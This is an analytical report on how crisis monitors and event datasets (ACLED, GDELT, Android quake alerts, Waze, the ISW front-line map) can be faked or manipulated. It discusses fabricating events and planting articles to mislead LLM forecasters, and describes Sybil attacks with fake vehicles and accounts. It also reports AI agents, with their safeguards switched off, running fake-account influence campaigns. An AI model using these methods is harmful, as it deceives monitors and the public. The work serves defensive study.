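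That rule is sensible, but Bayes' rule shows that it does little to catch invented small events in remote areas. Suppose that other sources report a real major battle 90% of the time and a real skirmish in a remote area 10% of the time, and never report something that did not happen. If no other source mentions a claimed event, the odds that it happened fall to a tenth of what they were for the battle, but only to nine tenths for the skirmish. An armed group that wanted to look stronger would therefore do better to invent thirty small ambushes than one major victory, and each ambush would add one to the event count.

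The group would first need ACLED to accept it as a source. ACLED compares a group's claims with other evidence and decides region by region whether to use them, so it has used Islamic State's Telegram reports about Iraq but not those about Burkina Faso. This check keeps out a new group whose reports are all invented, but it is less effective against one that reports accurately for a year and then starts to lie.

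ACLED's rules for recording death tolls make it easier to understate a toll than to exaggerate it. If reports disagree, the researchers record the lowest figure until they have a better one. They enter "dozens" as 12 and "hundreds" as 100. A rebel spokesman who exaggerates a massacre will therefore usually gain nothing, while a government can play one down by publishing a low figure, which may stand for months. ACLED warns that deaths are typically the least accurate part of conflict reporting.

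Governments can also keep events out of the data by arresting reporters or shutting down the internet. ACLED responds mainly by working with local groups, some of which stay anonymous for their safety. As with the Libya map, anonymity protects the witnesses but prevents outsiders from tracing a report to its source.

In *Assessing Challenges*, a November 2025 talk, ACLED's head of data collection, Hart, named disinformation and political control of the media as central problems. He recommended direct relationships with local journalists and monitoring groups. These relationships are expensive, and funding cuts have weakened local sources while automated datasets compete on speed. ACLED has responded by automating some collection and tagging and adjusting its reviews to release data sooner.

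### Which database is closer to the truth?

Researchers have compared these datasets several times, but they have no agreed standard to check them against. Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013) compared GDELT with ICEWS, another dataset, on protests in Egypt and Turkey in 2011 and 2012 and on fighting in Syria. The number of events in GDELT grew exponentially over time, while the number in ICEWS stayed fairly stable. GDELT, then a test version, contained many false positives. According to the comparison, nobody had a good record of what had really happened.

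ACLED's *Comparing Conflict Data* reviewed GDELT and four other datasets and concluded that differences in sources and coding rules can produce drastically different pictures of political violence. In a related study, Raleigh and two co-authors assessed four conflict datasets using ACLED's own data as the baseline. Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, objects that a baseline must at least be close to the truth, and that the study never established this for ACLED. Öberg's paper appeared in a series from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, which publishes a rival dataset, so neither side is disinterested. The objection is still right, because a dataset used as the baseline cannot score worse than the datasets compared with it.

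There are good reasons to trust ACLED more than GDELT for counting events, since ACLED's staff merge duplicates by hand and do not count each article as an incident. But we can't infer an error rate from these differences in method, let alone a rate for errors that someone has planted.

### Language models as coders and forecasters

Event data matter to an adversary partly because other systems rely on them. As HCSS's *Catching the Trigger* describes, forecasters feed automatically coded news events into conflict-prediction models because such data can register short-term changes.

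Language models could now take over much of the coding, although *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) concludes that they are not good independent annotators. Recent models may have narrowed the gap with human coders, but accuracy on ordinary articles is not enough. ACLED's protections against double counting and inflated death tolls are rules in a codebook, so a model that replaced its researchers would have to follow those rules even when an article's wording could lead it to break them. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) treats rule-following and predictive performance as separate questions.

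Companies already offer automated conflict data. GDELT Cloud's *Conflict Data* describes a product that generates records of battles, protests and riots from clusters of news stories. The product takes its categories from ACLED's codebook, so a customer who recognises them could easily assume that the records also go through ACLED's three reviews.

Other researchers have asked language models to forecast conflict directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 2, both now long out of date. The models made forecasts from what they had learned in training, and again with news retrieved through GDELT. In one experiment, the researchers also supplied GDELT's average scores for the tone of the news and the severity of events. The researchers checked the forecasts against deaths recorded by ACLED.

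A fabricated event that entered GDELT could mislead the forecaster. If it also entered ACLED, the mistaken forecast would be checked against the same false event and scored as correct. Better models would not remove this weakness. The risk is probably greatest in data voids, where little information is available. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, which also uses ACLED as its measure of real conflict, warns that GDELT under-represents local-language reporting from sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia. A few planted articles in English could make up much of what a forecaster finds about a district in these regions.

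Nobody appears to have publicly tested how well such an attack would work by planting false news and measuring the change in GDELT's or ACLED's records, or in a conflict forecast built on them. The weaknesses described here follow from the projects' published rules. The closest experimental evidence comes from researchers who planted fabricated articles for general AI forecasters.

### Android: phones as earthquake sensors

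Android phones contain an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen when the phone is turned. An earthquake sends out a fast, weak P-wave, followed by a slower S-wave that does most of the damage. If a phone lying still registers shaking that could be a P-wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that a server compares signals from many phones, checks whether they fit an earthquake, and estimates its location and magnitude. People further away can get a warning before the S-wave arrives. This works only because phone and internet signals travel faster than seismic waves (Harvard EPS, 2026). The system does not predict earthquakes.

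The earthquake server needs signals from many phones, because a single phone may have sent one after falling off a table. These repeated signals don't cause the problem that duplicate news articles do, because each phone makes its own measurement, while a hundred articles may all derive from one reporter.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. Google says that over a longer period the system detected more than 18,000 earthquakes and sent 790 million alerts to phones for over 2,000 of them. According to *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*, an Ars Technica article about the paper, three of the roughly 1,300 events that triggered alerts were false, or about 0.2%.

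Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, because heavy thunder shook phones across a whole area. The third happened when a different warning system sent a message that made many phones vibrate at once. In each case, every phone had measured real movement itself, but their agreement was poor corroboration for an earthquake because something else had moved them all. The team has since improved its model of how sound shakes phones. According to the article, the vibrating message is fairly easy to allow for in software.

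The phone alert system's worst known miss was the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck southern Türkiye on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 50,000 people. The BBC reported in July 2025 that the system had detected the earthquake but put its magnitude below 5. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the system underestimated the energy by a factor of more than 20,000. It sent only 469 of its strongest warnings, which take over the screen and play a loud sound, although about ten million people were close enough to need one.

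Google says the median error of its first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. An error of 0.25 corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 in energy. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. The system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted over 16 million users. The study reports a precision of 99% and a true-positive figure of 90%. On the usual meaning of those terms, almost every alert was justified, but about one in ten warranted alerts were not sent.

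Some such errors result from the need to send alerts quickly. Each second of collecting more signals shortens the warning by a second, and no human reviewer could take part in a decision that has to be made in five or ten seconds.

### What an adversary would have to fake

To fake an earthquake, an adversary would need many phones in one region to report shaking, at times that fit a wave spreading out from a single point. The adversary could simulate the phones, as people have done to deceive traffic maps, or make real phones move, as the vibrating message did when it caused a false alert. Hiding an earthquake would require disabling thousands of phones or cutting their connection, and few people stand to gain from delaying the news by half a minute. The rate of three false alerts in 1,300 comes from ordinary operation, so it does not measure how well the system would resist deliberate deception.

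Another advantage of physical sensing over text is that people soon discover its mistakes. They know within a minute or so whether the ground shook, and conventional seismic networks record it independently, so Google can count its errors and correct the software. If GDELT or ACLED records a false report of an ambush in a village without reporters, perhaps nobody will ever find out.

Sensors can also help to check text reports. A false report of a collapsed building is harder to sustain if no phone in the city has registered shaking, because the forger would have to deceive two very different systems. This check works only for events that leave a physical trace, and it works much less well if the trace is a reading from a single unguarded instrument. Monitors still depend on people's accounts to establish who fired on a crowd or whether an army has crossed a border, because an accelerometer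 cannot register either.

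## Fake vehicles on Waze and defences against fake identities

Traffic apps also infer events from large numbers of phones, and researchers have tested how a live one responds when many of those phones are fake. Waze is a navigation app that had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. It estimates traffic speeds from the positions that drivers' phones send, and drivers can use it to report accidents and hazards. These reports come from accounts, and one person can run many accounts. Any crisis monitor that counts witnesses has the same weakness.

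### Why fake identities are hard to exclude

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on networks of computers that know each other only through messages. Douceur asked how one such computer could tell whether two others were really different. A trusted authority could settle this by issuing each participant a single identity, but Douceur examined what is possible without one.

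The computer could test each participant directly by setting a puzzle that takes most of a machine's capacity to solve within a short deadline. An adversary with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old phone, an adversary whose server is 1,000 times as powerful can pose as 1,000 phones. Everyone also has to solve the puzzle at the same time, because otherwise the adversary can finish it under one name and start again under the next.

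Alternatively, members could vouch for newcomers. But if the system accepts anyone q members vouch for, q dishonest members can admit as many fake identities as they like.

Douceur concluded that, without an authority, a system can keep out fakes only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they are all tested at once, and more participants must vouch for each identity than there are dishonest participants. No large system is likely to meet these conditions. A crisis monitor is less likely than most to meet them, because its reports arrive over hours or days from anyone with a signal. Later defences have mostly tried to limit the number of fakes or make them harder to create.

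### What simulated vehicles did to Waze

*Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes software that imitated phones in moving cars and that Waze's servers accepted as real. A single simulated phone could place a false accident, hazard or road closure on the map at any of the more than 50 locations tested. The report stayed up for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row marked it as "not there", and other simulated phones could keep it on the map by confirming it. Google Maps copied the false accidents and roadworks from Waze without checking them.

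On an empty road, one slow simulated car was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam. This worked on all 18 roads that the researchers tried in five US states and British Columbia. On a busy road the fake cars would have to outvote real ones, so the researchers ran groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same point to infer how Waze combined their speeds. Their formula was

$$S=\frac{S_{\text{maj}}\,N_{\text{maj}}+S_{\text{avg}}\,N_{\text{min}}}{N_{\text{maj}}+N_{\text{min}}}$$

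where N<sub>maj</sub> and N<sub>min</sub> are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S<sub>maj</sub> is the speed of the larger group, and S<sub>avg</sub> is the average speed of all the cars.

This rule gives the majority extra weight, which is a good defence against a few faulty or dishonest phones. Suppose ten real cars are travelling at 65 miles per hour on a highway where Waze shows a jam below 40. Nine fake cars moving at 10 miles per hour lower the formula's estimate to 53, so no jam appears. Eleven lower it to 22, and a jam appears, because the fakes are now the majority and the rule discounts the real drivers.

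An attacker needed little computing power to make fake vehicles outnumber real ones. One ordinary server ran 1,000 simulated vehicles using 2% of its processor and 11% of its memory, and the researchers estimated that it could have run tens of thousands. They sent all 1,000 slowly along a secluded Texas highway. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept showing it for the full hour of the test. Waze automatically redirects drivers when a detour looks quicker than a congested route, so a fake jam can divert real traffic.

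The researchers' university ethics board approved the study, and they took care not to redirect anyone. They chose remote roads, worked mostly between 2 and 5 in the morning, and continuously scanned the app for real users nearby, stopping if one appeared. In the traffic-jam experiments they had to stop only twice. Because of these precautions, the fake cars' data never had to outweigh data from real drivers, and the evidence that it could comes from tests in which both sides were simulated.

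### How Waze replied

Attackers could also use simulated vehicles to follow real users, because the app showed the positions of nearby drivers. Wang and colleagues first tried to alert Google in November 2014. By October 2015 the app had cut the location data it sent by a factor of nearly ten, although the company said this was to save energy.

In April 2016 the news site Fusion published a story by a journalist whom the team had tracked, with permission, for three days. Waze replied the next day. According to Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack*, the company said it had added safeguards to "prevent ghost riders from affecting system behavior". It also said that nobody had carried out such activities in the real world without the participants' knowledge, though the journalist noted that this was true only as far as Waze knew.

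Splinter's *The trick that let hackers keep tracking Waze users* reports that a student on the team got around the fix, decoding the app's newly disguised messages in a day and filling the map with ghost cars again. Waze then began working with the researchers. It removed a detail that had let them recognise the same driver on different trips, and required users to confirm a phone number by text message before they could see other users' identifying details. The team got past the text-message check with a temporary number.

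Most of these changes protected drivers' privacy and did little to prevent false traffic reports. But the tests are about a decade old, and Waze may be much harder to deceive now.

Real phones can produce a similar effect. In 2019 the artist Simon Weckert had a cart of 99 phones, all running Google Maps, pulled through Berlin. His video, released in early 2020, shows green streets turning red on the map. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), Weckert later said that the cart had to keep moving and the street had to be empty, because one vehicle passing at normal speed was enough to clear the jam from the map. Under the formula inferred for Waze, 99 slow phones would have far outweighed one fast one. Google Maps evidently combined its reports differently, perhaps by treating a tight cluster of phones as one vehicle. A Google Maps engineer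 said the demonstration was possible, and Google said it liked creative uses of the product.

### Finding fakes by who has met whom

Wang and colleagues considered checking phones one at a time, using such things as email addresses, text messages, serial numbers and tests meant to tell humans from software. They found all these checks unreliable, because an adversary who controls the phone, or the program imitating it, can usually supply whatever the check requires. They proposed looking instead at which phones had been near each other.

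When two Waze users appear to be close together, the server has one phone broadcast a random code over short-range Wi-Fi. The other phone proves it is nearby by sending the code back to the server. On a highway at about 65 miles per hour, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

Each confirmed meeting creates a link between the two accounts, and repeated meetings strengthen it. Over time the links form a graph, with accounts as points and meetings as the lines between them. An adversary can invent meetings among the fakes, but simulated cars cannot pick up a radio signal on a real road, so someone has to carry a real phone past real cars to connect them to honest drivers. The fakes therefore form a region joined to the rest of the graph by relatively few links, which researchers call attack edges.

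An existing algorithm called SybilRank looks for such regions. It starts from a few trusted points, which for Waze could be public Wi-Fi networks at known addresses. It then calculates where short random walks from these points are likely to end, with each step more likely to follow a stronger link. Few walks cross the attack edges, so few end at a fake. The algorithm divides each account's probability by the total strength of its links, so that an account doesn't rank higher merely for having many. It then ranks the accounts by the result, which should put the fakes at the bottom.

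The researchers had no suitable records of real drivers' meetings, so they simulated 10,000 honest drivers and 1,000 fakes. They measured how often the algorithm ranked a random fake below a random honest driver, where 50% is no better than guessing. When the adversary connected the fakes through a single real phone, the figure stayed above 98%, even with 50,000 attack edges. Smaller groups were somewhat harder to find, and the figure fell to 95% for 50 fakes and 90% for 20.

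When the adversary spread the links across about 500 real phones, the method's ranking was no better than chance. Driving 500 phones around is a serious obstacle for a prankster, but probably not for a government. Drivers who refuse the app access to Wi-Fi get no links, and drivers in a city without a trusted point may look suspicious because few links connect them to the rest of the graph.

New accounts have the same problem because they have no links to other accounts yet. To illustrate the error rates, Wang and colleagues treated the lowest-ranked 10% of accounts as fake. That is 1,100 of the 11,000 accounts, but only 1,000 were fake, so even a perfect ranking would flag 100 honest drivers. They suggest that Waze give new accounts less weight until they have formed some links, which may take only one trip. This would do little harm on an ordinary commute, but in a disaster it would give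 less weight to reports from people who installed the app to report what had just happened to them.

A record of who has met whom is also dangerous, because police who obtained it after a protest could work out who had been in the crowd. A conflict monitor that used this defence would have to protect the record from the parties to the conflict.

### Friendship as evidence of identity

The idea of looking for a thinly connected region came from earlier work on social networks. SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit use links between people who trust each other, and need no central authority. In SybilGuard, each account's software traces a long path through the network, following fixed directions at every point. One member accepts another if their paths cross. Two paths that pass along the same link in the same direction merge and stay together, so all the fakes behind one attack edge have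 to share a path. Each path can register only one account, and the shared path has a limited number of steps left after it crosses the attack edge, which limits how many fakes can enter.

In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues compare SybilLimit with SybilGuard in a simulated network of a million honest members. SybilGuard accepts nearly 2,000 fakes for each attack edge (a trust link between an honest member and a fake one), so an adversary needs the trust of about 500 honest people for the fakes to outnumber the honest members. SybilLimit accepts about 10, which raises that requirement to nearly 100,000 people. As the number of members n grows, the limit on fakes per attack edge grows in proportion to √n log n for SybilGuard, but only log n for SybilLimit.

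Both limits assume that the honest network is *fast mixing*, meaning that a random walk soon becomes about equally likely to end on any link, wherever it began. Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on data from three real networks and concluded that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, object that this test was indirect and that Yu and colleagues had first removed the least connected members. Mohaisen and colleagues measured mixing directly and found that even a fairly loose standard required 100 to 400 steps on networks such as Facebook and YouTube, and 1,500 to 2,500 on LiveJournal, a blogging site.

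Longer walks weaken the defence. With g attack edges and n honest members, the chance that a walk of l steps reaches a fake identity is at most gl/n. For 1,000 attack edges and a million members, that limit is 1% for a walk of 10 steps and 40% for a walk of 400. But short walks may not reach honest people in distant communities, and the system may then reject those people. A village whose people mostly know one another and have few outside contacts looks much like a cluster of fakes, even though it is the kind of place a conflict monitor most needs to hear from.

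The other assumption is that fake accounts struggle to befriend real users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues examined about 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. More than 70% had no links to other fakes and had befriended only real users, often using photographs of attractive young people. The largest connected group of fakes, with 63,541 accounts, had 9.8 million links to real users, or about 155 each. A limit of ten fakes per link is useless against such a group, because it would allow more than 1,500 times as many fakes as the group contained.

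SybilLimit's designers meant links to represent much stronger trust than a Renren friendship. But Mohaisen and colleagues found that networks based on real acquaintance, such as those of physicists who have written papers together, mix especially slowly. Designers therefore have to choose between links that fakes can easily obtain and links that leave honest communities poorly connected. In *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, Alvisi et al., who work on such defences themselves, acknowledge a gap between the theory's assumptions and real attacks.

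More recent work has not solved this problem. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) studies currencies whose members certify one another. It proves a limit on the number of fake identities but calls the limit "rather huge", and notes that one of the protective rules slows the network's growth. The Wi-Fi scheme for Waze avoids part of the problem, since an attacker cannot make a stranger's phone record a meeting by winning the stranger's trust.

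Renren had more success detecting fake accounts by their behaviour. The fakes sent friend requests rapidly, and strangers accepted only 26% of them, compared with 79% for normal users. A detector based on such signs caught about 99% of the fakes in a test set and wrongly flagged 0.5% of real users. Renren used it to ban around 100,000 accounts in about six months. An adversary could avoid some of these signs by sending fewer requests.

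### What an account costs

Many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, and there is now a market for these confirmations. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, tracks their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge, where the researchers are based, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

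A thousand confirmations therefore cost about $80 at the average Russian price and $4,930 at the average Japanese price. The Japanese price might deter a prankster, but it is unlikely to deter a government planning a pretext for war. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts appear to rise before national elections, so some buyers evidently pay the higher prices. A fee is also a resource test of the kind Douceur analysed, since someone with a thousand times as much money can buy a thousand times as many identities. Any fee high enough to deter an intelligence service would exclude nearly every witness.

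Requiring photo identification for SIM cards makes fake identities more expensive, but it also ties each phone number to a name. The Libya crisis map did not accept text messages, to protect witnesses from being identified through their numbers.

*Device attestation* is another way to make fake identities more expensive. A chip in the phone signs a statement that the message came from a genuine phone running an unaltered app. If Waze had accepted only such messages, the researchers could probably not have run 1,000 vehicles on one server. An adversary would need 1,000 real phones, which would cost $50,000 at $50 each. But Weckert's phones were all genuine and would have passed. Attestation also does not establish who is holding the phone or whether the report is true. Everyone also has to trust an authority, the manufacturer that put the key in the chip, as Douceur pointed out about an early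 system of the same kind.

For a crisis monitor, the drawback is that many witnesses do not report through an approved app on a recent phone. They may borrow a phone, use an old or modified one, or tell a relative abroad, who then posts for them.

### Personhood credentials

A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has not already registered with the same service. A trusted issuer checks each person once, perhaps against an identity document or in a face-to-face meeting, and gives them a secret key. The key produces a different pseudonym for each service but always the same one for a given service, so a service can recognise a repeat registration, and two services cannot link their records of the same person. In principle, a monitor could use these credentials to count witnesses without learning their names.

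It also requires an authority, which the social-network schemes were meant to avoid. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only trusted certification could exclude fakes completely, and that the certifier must ensure each participant gets exactly one identity. In a civil war there may be no such certifier. A government that issues credentials could give its agents several thousand extra ones or deny credentials to a region in revolt. If a monitor accepts several issuers to avoid depending on one, the same person may be able to get a credential from each.

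In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) support stronger proof of identity but warn against relying on it. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks endanger privacy, and thieves can take over verified accounts. Real-name rules may deter bots but also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They therefore favour verified but anonymous posting, with repeated checks to limit hijacking.

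These measures would help, but staying anonymous to a website is not always enough to protect the person reporting. If few people in a town hold a credential, a report that shows it came from one of them considerably narrows the search for its author. The issuer's list of holders would be useful to a secret police force even if it did not show who had posted what. People who had no credential before the crisis would probably struggle to get one during a bombardment.

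A credential is most useful when people already have one for other reasons and its issuer has no stake in the event, as might be true of an earthquake in a peaceful country. Even then, it limits only how many identities each person can use. An adversary can still pay a hundred real people to lie, or rent their credentials.

### Accounts that AI agents run

The Renren fakes were easy to recognise partly because simple tools ran them in bulk. Language models can now give each account its own believable character. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their words, and adapt to the reactions they get. They point out that detectors usually flag accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Accounts with different slang, faces and posting times would no longer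 stand out.

Some of this has now happened. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, September 2026) cites US officials and security researchers who say that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents built on freely available Chinese models. The agents autonomously opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would have prevented this. The campaigns were crude, but the officials, who spoke anonymously, said they were among the first in which such agents had handled every stage.

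A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. The two claims are compatible, because an agent can open accounts and post without learning from the replies or keeping up a character for months. They expect mixed operations first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and software handling volume and translation.

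The cases that OpenAI described in October 2026 fit that expectation better than they fit the idea of a swarm. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one that used fake journalists and a think tank. The Iranian operation also posted comments en masse. A fake journalist whose articles appear in real outlets may deceive a monitor more effectively than a thousand new accounts, since many monitors give the press more weight than individual posts.

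DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion. But an adversary who targets a crisis monitor does not need to persuade the public. If software raises an alert when it counts fifty posts from a town, fifty fake accounts can trigger it even if no human reads their posts.

The risk is greatest where few real people are online. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues examine Mali and Ethiopia, and cite an estimate that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. They warn that observers who gauge public feeling from social media may mistake a manufactured consensus among internet users for national opinion. A monitor that relies on witnesses' posts faces the same problem, because in a district with twenty regular posters, a few dozen fake accounts would outnumber the real ones.

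AI has weakened defences that depend on physical presence less than those that depend on an account's writing or behaviour. Although an AI agent can write a thousand different reports of an explosion, it cannot carry a phone past a real driver or answer the door when a neighbour comes to check.

### Using accounts that nobody can vouch for

A monitor that ignored every new or unverified account would be hard for fake accounts to outvote, but it would miss many of the first witnesses. Another option is to limit the combined weight of these accounts. If the monitor treats them all as one report, they raise the probability of a crisis from 1% to about 5% in the earlier example with invented numbers, whether there are ten or ten thousand. That may be too little for a public alert, but enough for someone to phone the local hospital or check a webcam.

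The limit is a problem when the accounts are real, because ten thousand frightened people would count as one until somebody confirmed their story. In a town under a communications blackout, that could take days. An adversary could also flood the monitor, since anyone who can prompt a phone call with $5 worth of accounts can prompt hundreds of calls. The staff would then need to decide which towns to check first, and would probably rely on the few sources they already trusted.

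## Tampering with trusted sources: the AP account, the Myrnohrad map and the Paris thermometer

Relying on a few trusted sources protects a monitor against crowds of fake accounts, but one false entry in a trusted source can then be enough to deceive it. Since 2013, false information has appeared in at least three sources that most monitors would rightly trust: a news agency's Twitter account, a research institute's war map and a national weather service's thermometer.

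### The hacked Associated Press account

At 1:07 pm Washington time on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, falsely reported that two explosions had hit the White House and hurt President Barack Obama. Hackers had taken over the account, which had nearly two million followers. According to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), the takeover followed attempts at phishing, or tricking people into revealing passwords, on AP's corporate network.

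The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, quickly fell about 143 points, or 1%. KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets* cites a Reuters estimate that the companies in a broader index, the S&P 500, lost $136.5 billion in value. AP announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false. By about 1:13, stocks, bonds and oil were trading roughly where they had been before, the Associated Press (2013) reported. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes, by which time users had retweeted the message about 4,000 times, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

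Trading software probably made the fall steeper, but it is unclear whether software started it. In the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, Rogow (2013) blames a program that searched trusted news sources for words such as "explosion" and "White House". Programs that follow price movements then joined the selling. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) also treats the role of trading bots as settled. But Eric Hunsader, who runs the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that people probably traded first. The first high-speed firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading programs respond within milliseconds.

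The 15-second gap is weak evidence, because a program could have received tweets through a slow feed or waited for retweets. Two weeks later, regulators had still not identified the first seller. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* concludes that the speed of events and the secrecy of the algorithms make it hard to tell what caused what.

Under either explanation, some traders sold because prices were falling, and prices were falling because others had believed the tweet. A program that took the fall as confirmation of an attack would have counted the same tweet twice.

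Some firms avoided the crash. Rogow reports that their software looked for confirmation from other verified sources and checked where tweets about the event were coming from. When it found no support for AP's claim, it automatically stopped the trade. This is rare evidence of a defence that worked in a real incident, although Rogow does not name the firms or say how often the checks made them miss true news.

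Checking for a second source was an unusually good test here because so many reporters work at the White House. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AP's tweet alone made an attack 90% likely, that a real attack would produce an independent report within a minute 95% of the time, and that no such report would appear if there was no attack. A minute of silence then lowers the probability of an attack to 31%. Within 60 seconds, several Twitter users were also asking whether the report was true, according to *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022).

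Even checking another AP channel would have helped expose the false tweet. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the message never appeared on AP's news wire, which supplies stories to other media. Whether two sources are independent depends on what might have gone wrong. Hackers who had stolen a Twitter password could not necessarily write to the wire. But if an AP reporter had made a mistake, the wire could not have provided independent confirmation, because both channels would have carried the same reporter's work.

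At least two groups claimed responsibility. The US Justice Department later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, which says it hacks in support of President Bashar al-Assad. The charges cover a false tweet about the White House in April 2013 from a "prominent media organization". The group's stated support for Assad suggests a political motive, but anyone who knew about the tweet in advance could have made money by selling shares just before it and buying them back minutes later.

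### How betting creates a motive

On a prediction market, people bet on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price is roughly the probability that bettors give the event. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, takes bets on wars, elections and the weather. By mid-November 2025 it had nearly 100 open bets on the Russian-Ukrainian war, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket*.

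The rules of a bet often name one public record that will settle it, such as a map or a thermometer. Someone who can change that record can win without changing the event. If the contract costs c dollars and the attempt to change the record succeeds with probability s, the average profit on each dollar staked is

$$\frac{s}{c}-1$$

At a price of 0.3 cents, even a 1% chance of success more than triples the stake on average, before counting costs and the risk of arrest. The most profitable events to fake are therefore those that almost everyone expects not to happen. The main limit on the profit is how much money other people have bet against the event.

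Betting also widens the range of possible adversaries. A bettor may need a map to misplace the front line in a small town for only a few minutes. Neither army would gain much from such an error even if it lasted a night, so operators of a crisis monitor who considered only the armies might reasonably assume that nobody would bother to falsify the map.

### The Myrnohrad map

The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, publishes an interactive map of the front lines in Ukraine, and Polymarket has used it to settle bets. Bettors put $1.3 million into one bet on whether Russia would capture the eastern town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, some stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%.

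Shortly before the bet was settled, the map changed to show that Russia had taken a key intersection in Myrnohrad. There was no other sign of such an advance, and Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on its capture, and by the next morning the map no longer showed the advance.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), published on 17 November, confirms an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, Washington time. It adds that the edit was gone before the next day's work began and did not affect later maps. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* places the edit just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington and many hours before the night the institute gave. This discrepancy remains unexplained,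 and it matters because much of the case for a betting motive depends on the timing.

On 18 November the institute removed the name of one of its researchers from the map's credits and from its website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher, but the institute did not confirm this. The published reports do not link the researcher, or anyone else at the institute, to a winning bet. The payout and the map's quick return to normal make it plausible that someone made the edit to win money or to help somebody else win it, but nobody has proved this.

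Some bettors also suspected an earlier change to the institute's map. On 29 October, just before another bet was settled, it showed that Russia had taken a railway in the city of Kupiansk, but two competing maps, DeepState and Liveuamap, did not. This is weaker evidence of tampering, because honest mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line and losing bettors have a reason to allege fraud.

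Checking a second map or waiting a day would probably have prevented the Myrnohrad payout. A crisis monitor could also have compared the maps and marked the advance as doubtful until another source reported it. That comparison would be less useful if the mapmakers relied on the same videos and military statements.

The institute now posts a note on the map when its team starts making changes, to warn that the map is provisional, and another when the day's changes are final. This helps anyone who might otherwise mistake a half-finished edit for a settled assessment, but as described it might not have stopped the Myrnohrad edit, which the institute says was made at night, outside its normal working hours. If the previous "final" note is still up, a rogue employee's change could appear under it. To prevent this, the software would have to mark every change as provisional automatically and require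 a second person to approve it.

The institute told 404 Media that it strongly objected to the use of its maps for betting. DeepState, a Ukrainian project, had a similar complaint when a tool for Polymarket users displayed its map without permission, and the tool's makers apologised and removed it. A source's owners may therefore not know how much money depends on their work, and may not protect it accordingly. A monitor's operators may also not know that a source they have trusted for years has become worth falsifying.

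### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket also took bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day, and settled them using one automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, owned by Météo-France, the national weather service. At about 7 pm on 6 April 2026, after an afternoon at around 18°C, the station's reading jumped to 21 or 22°C (reports differ) and then fell back.

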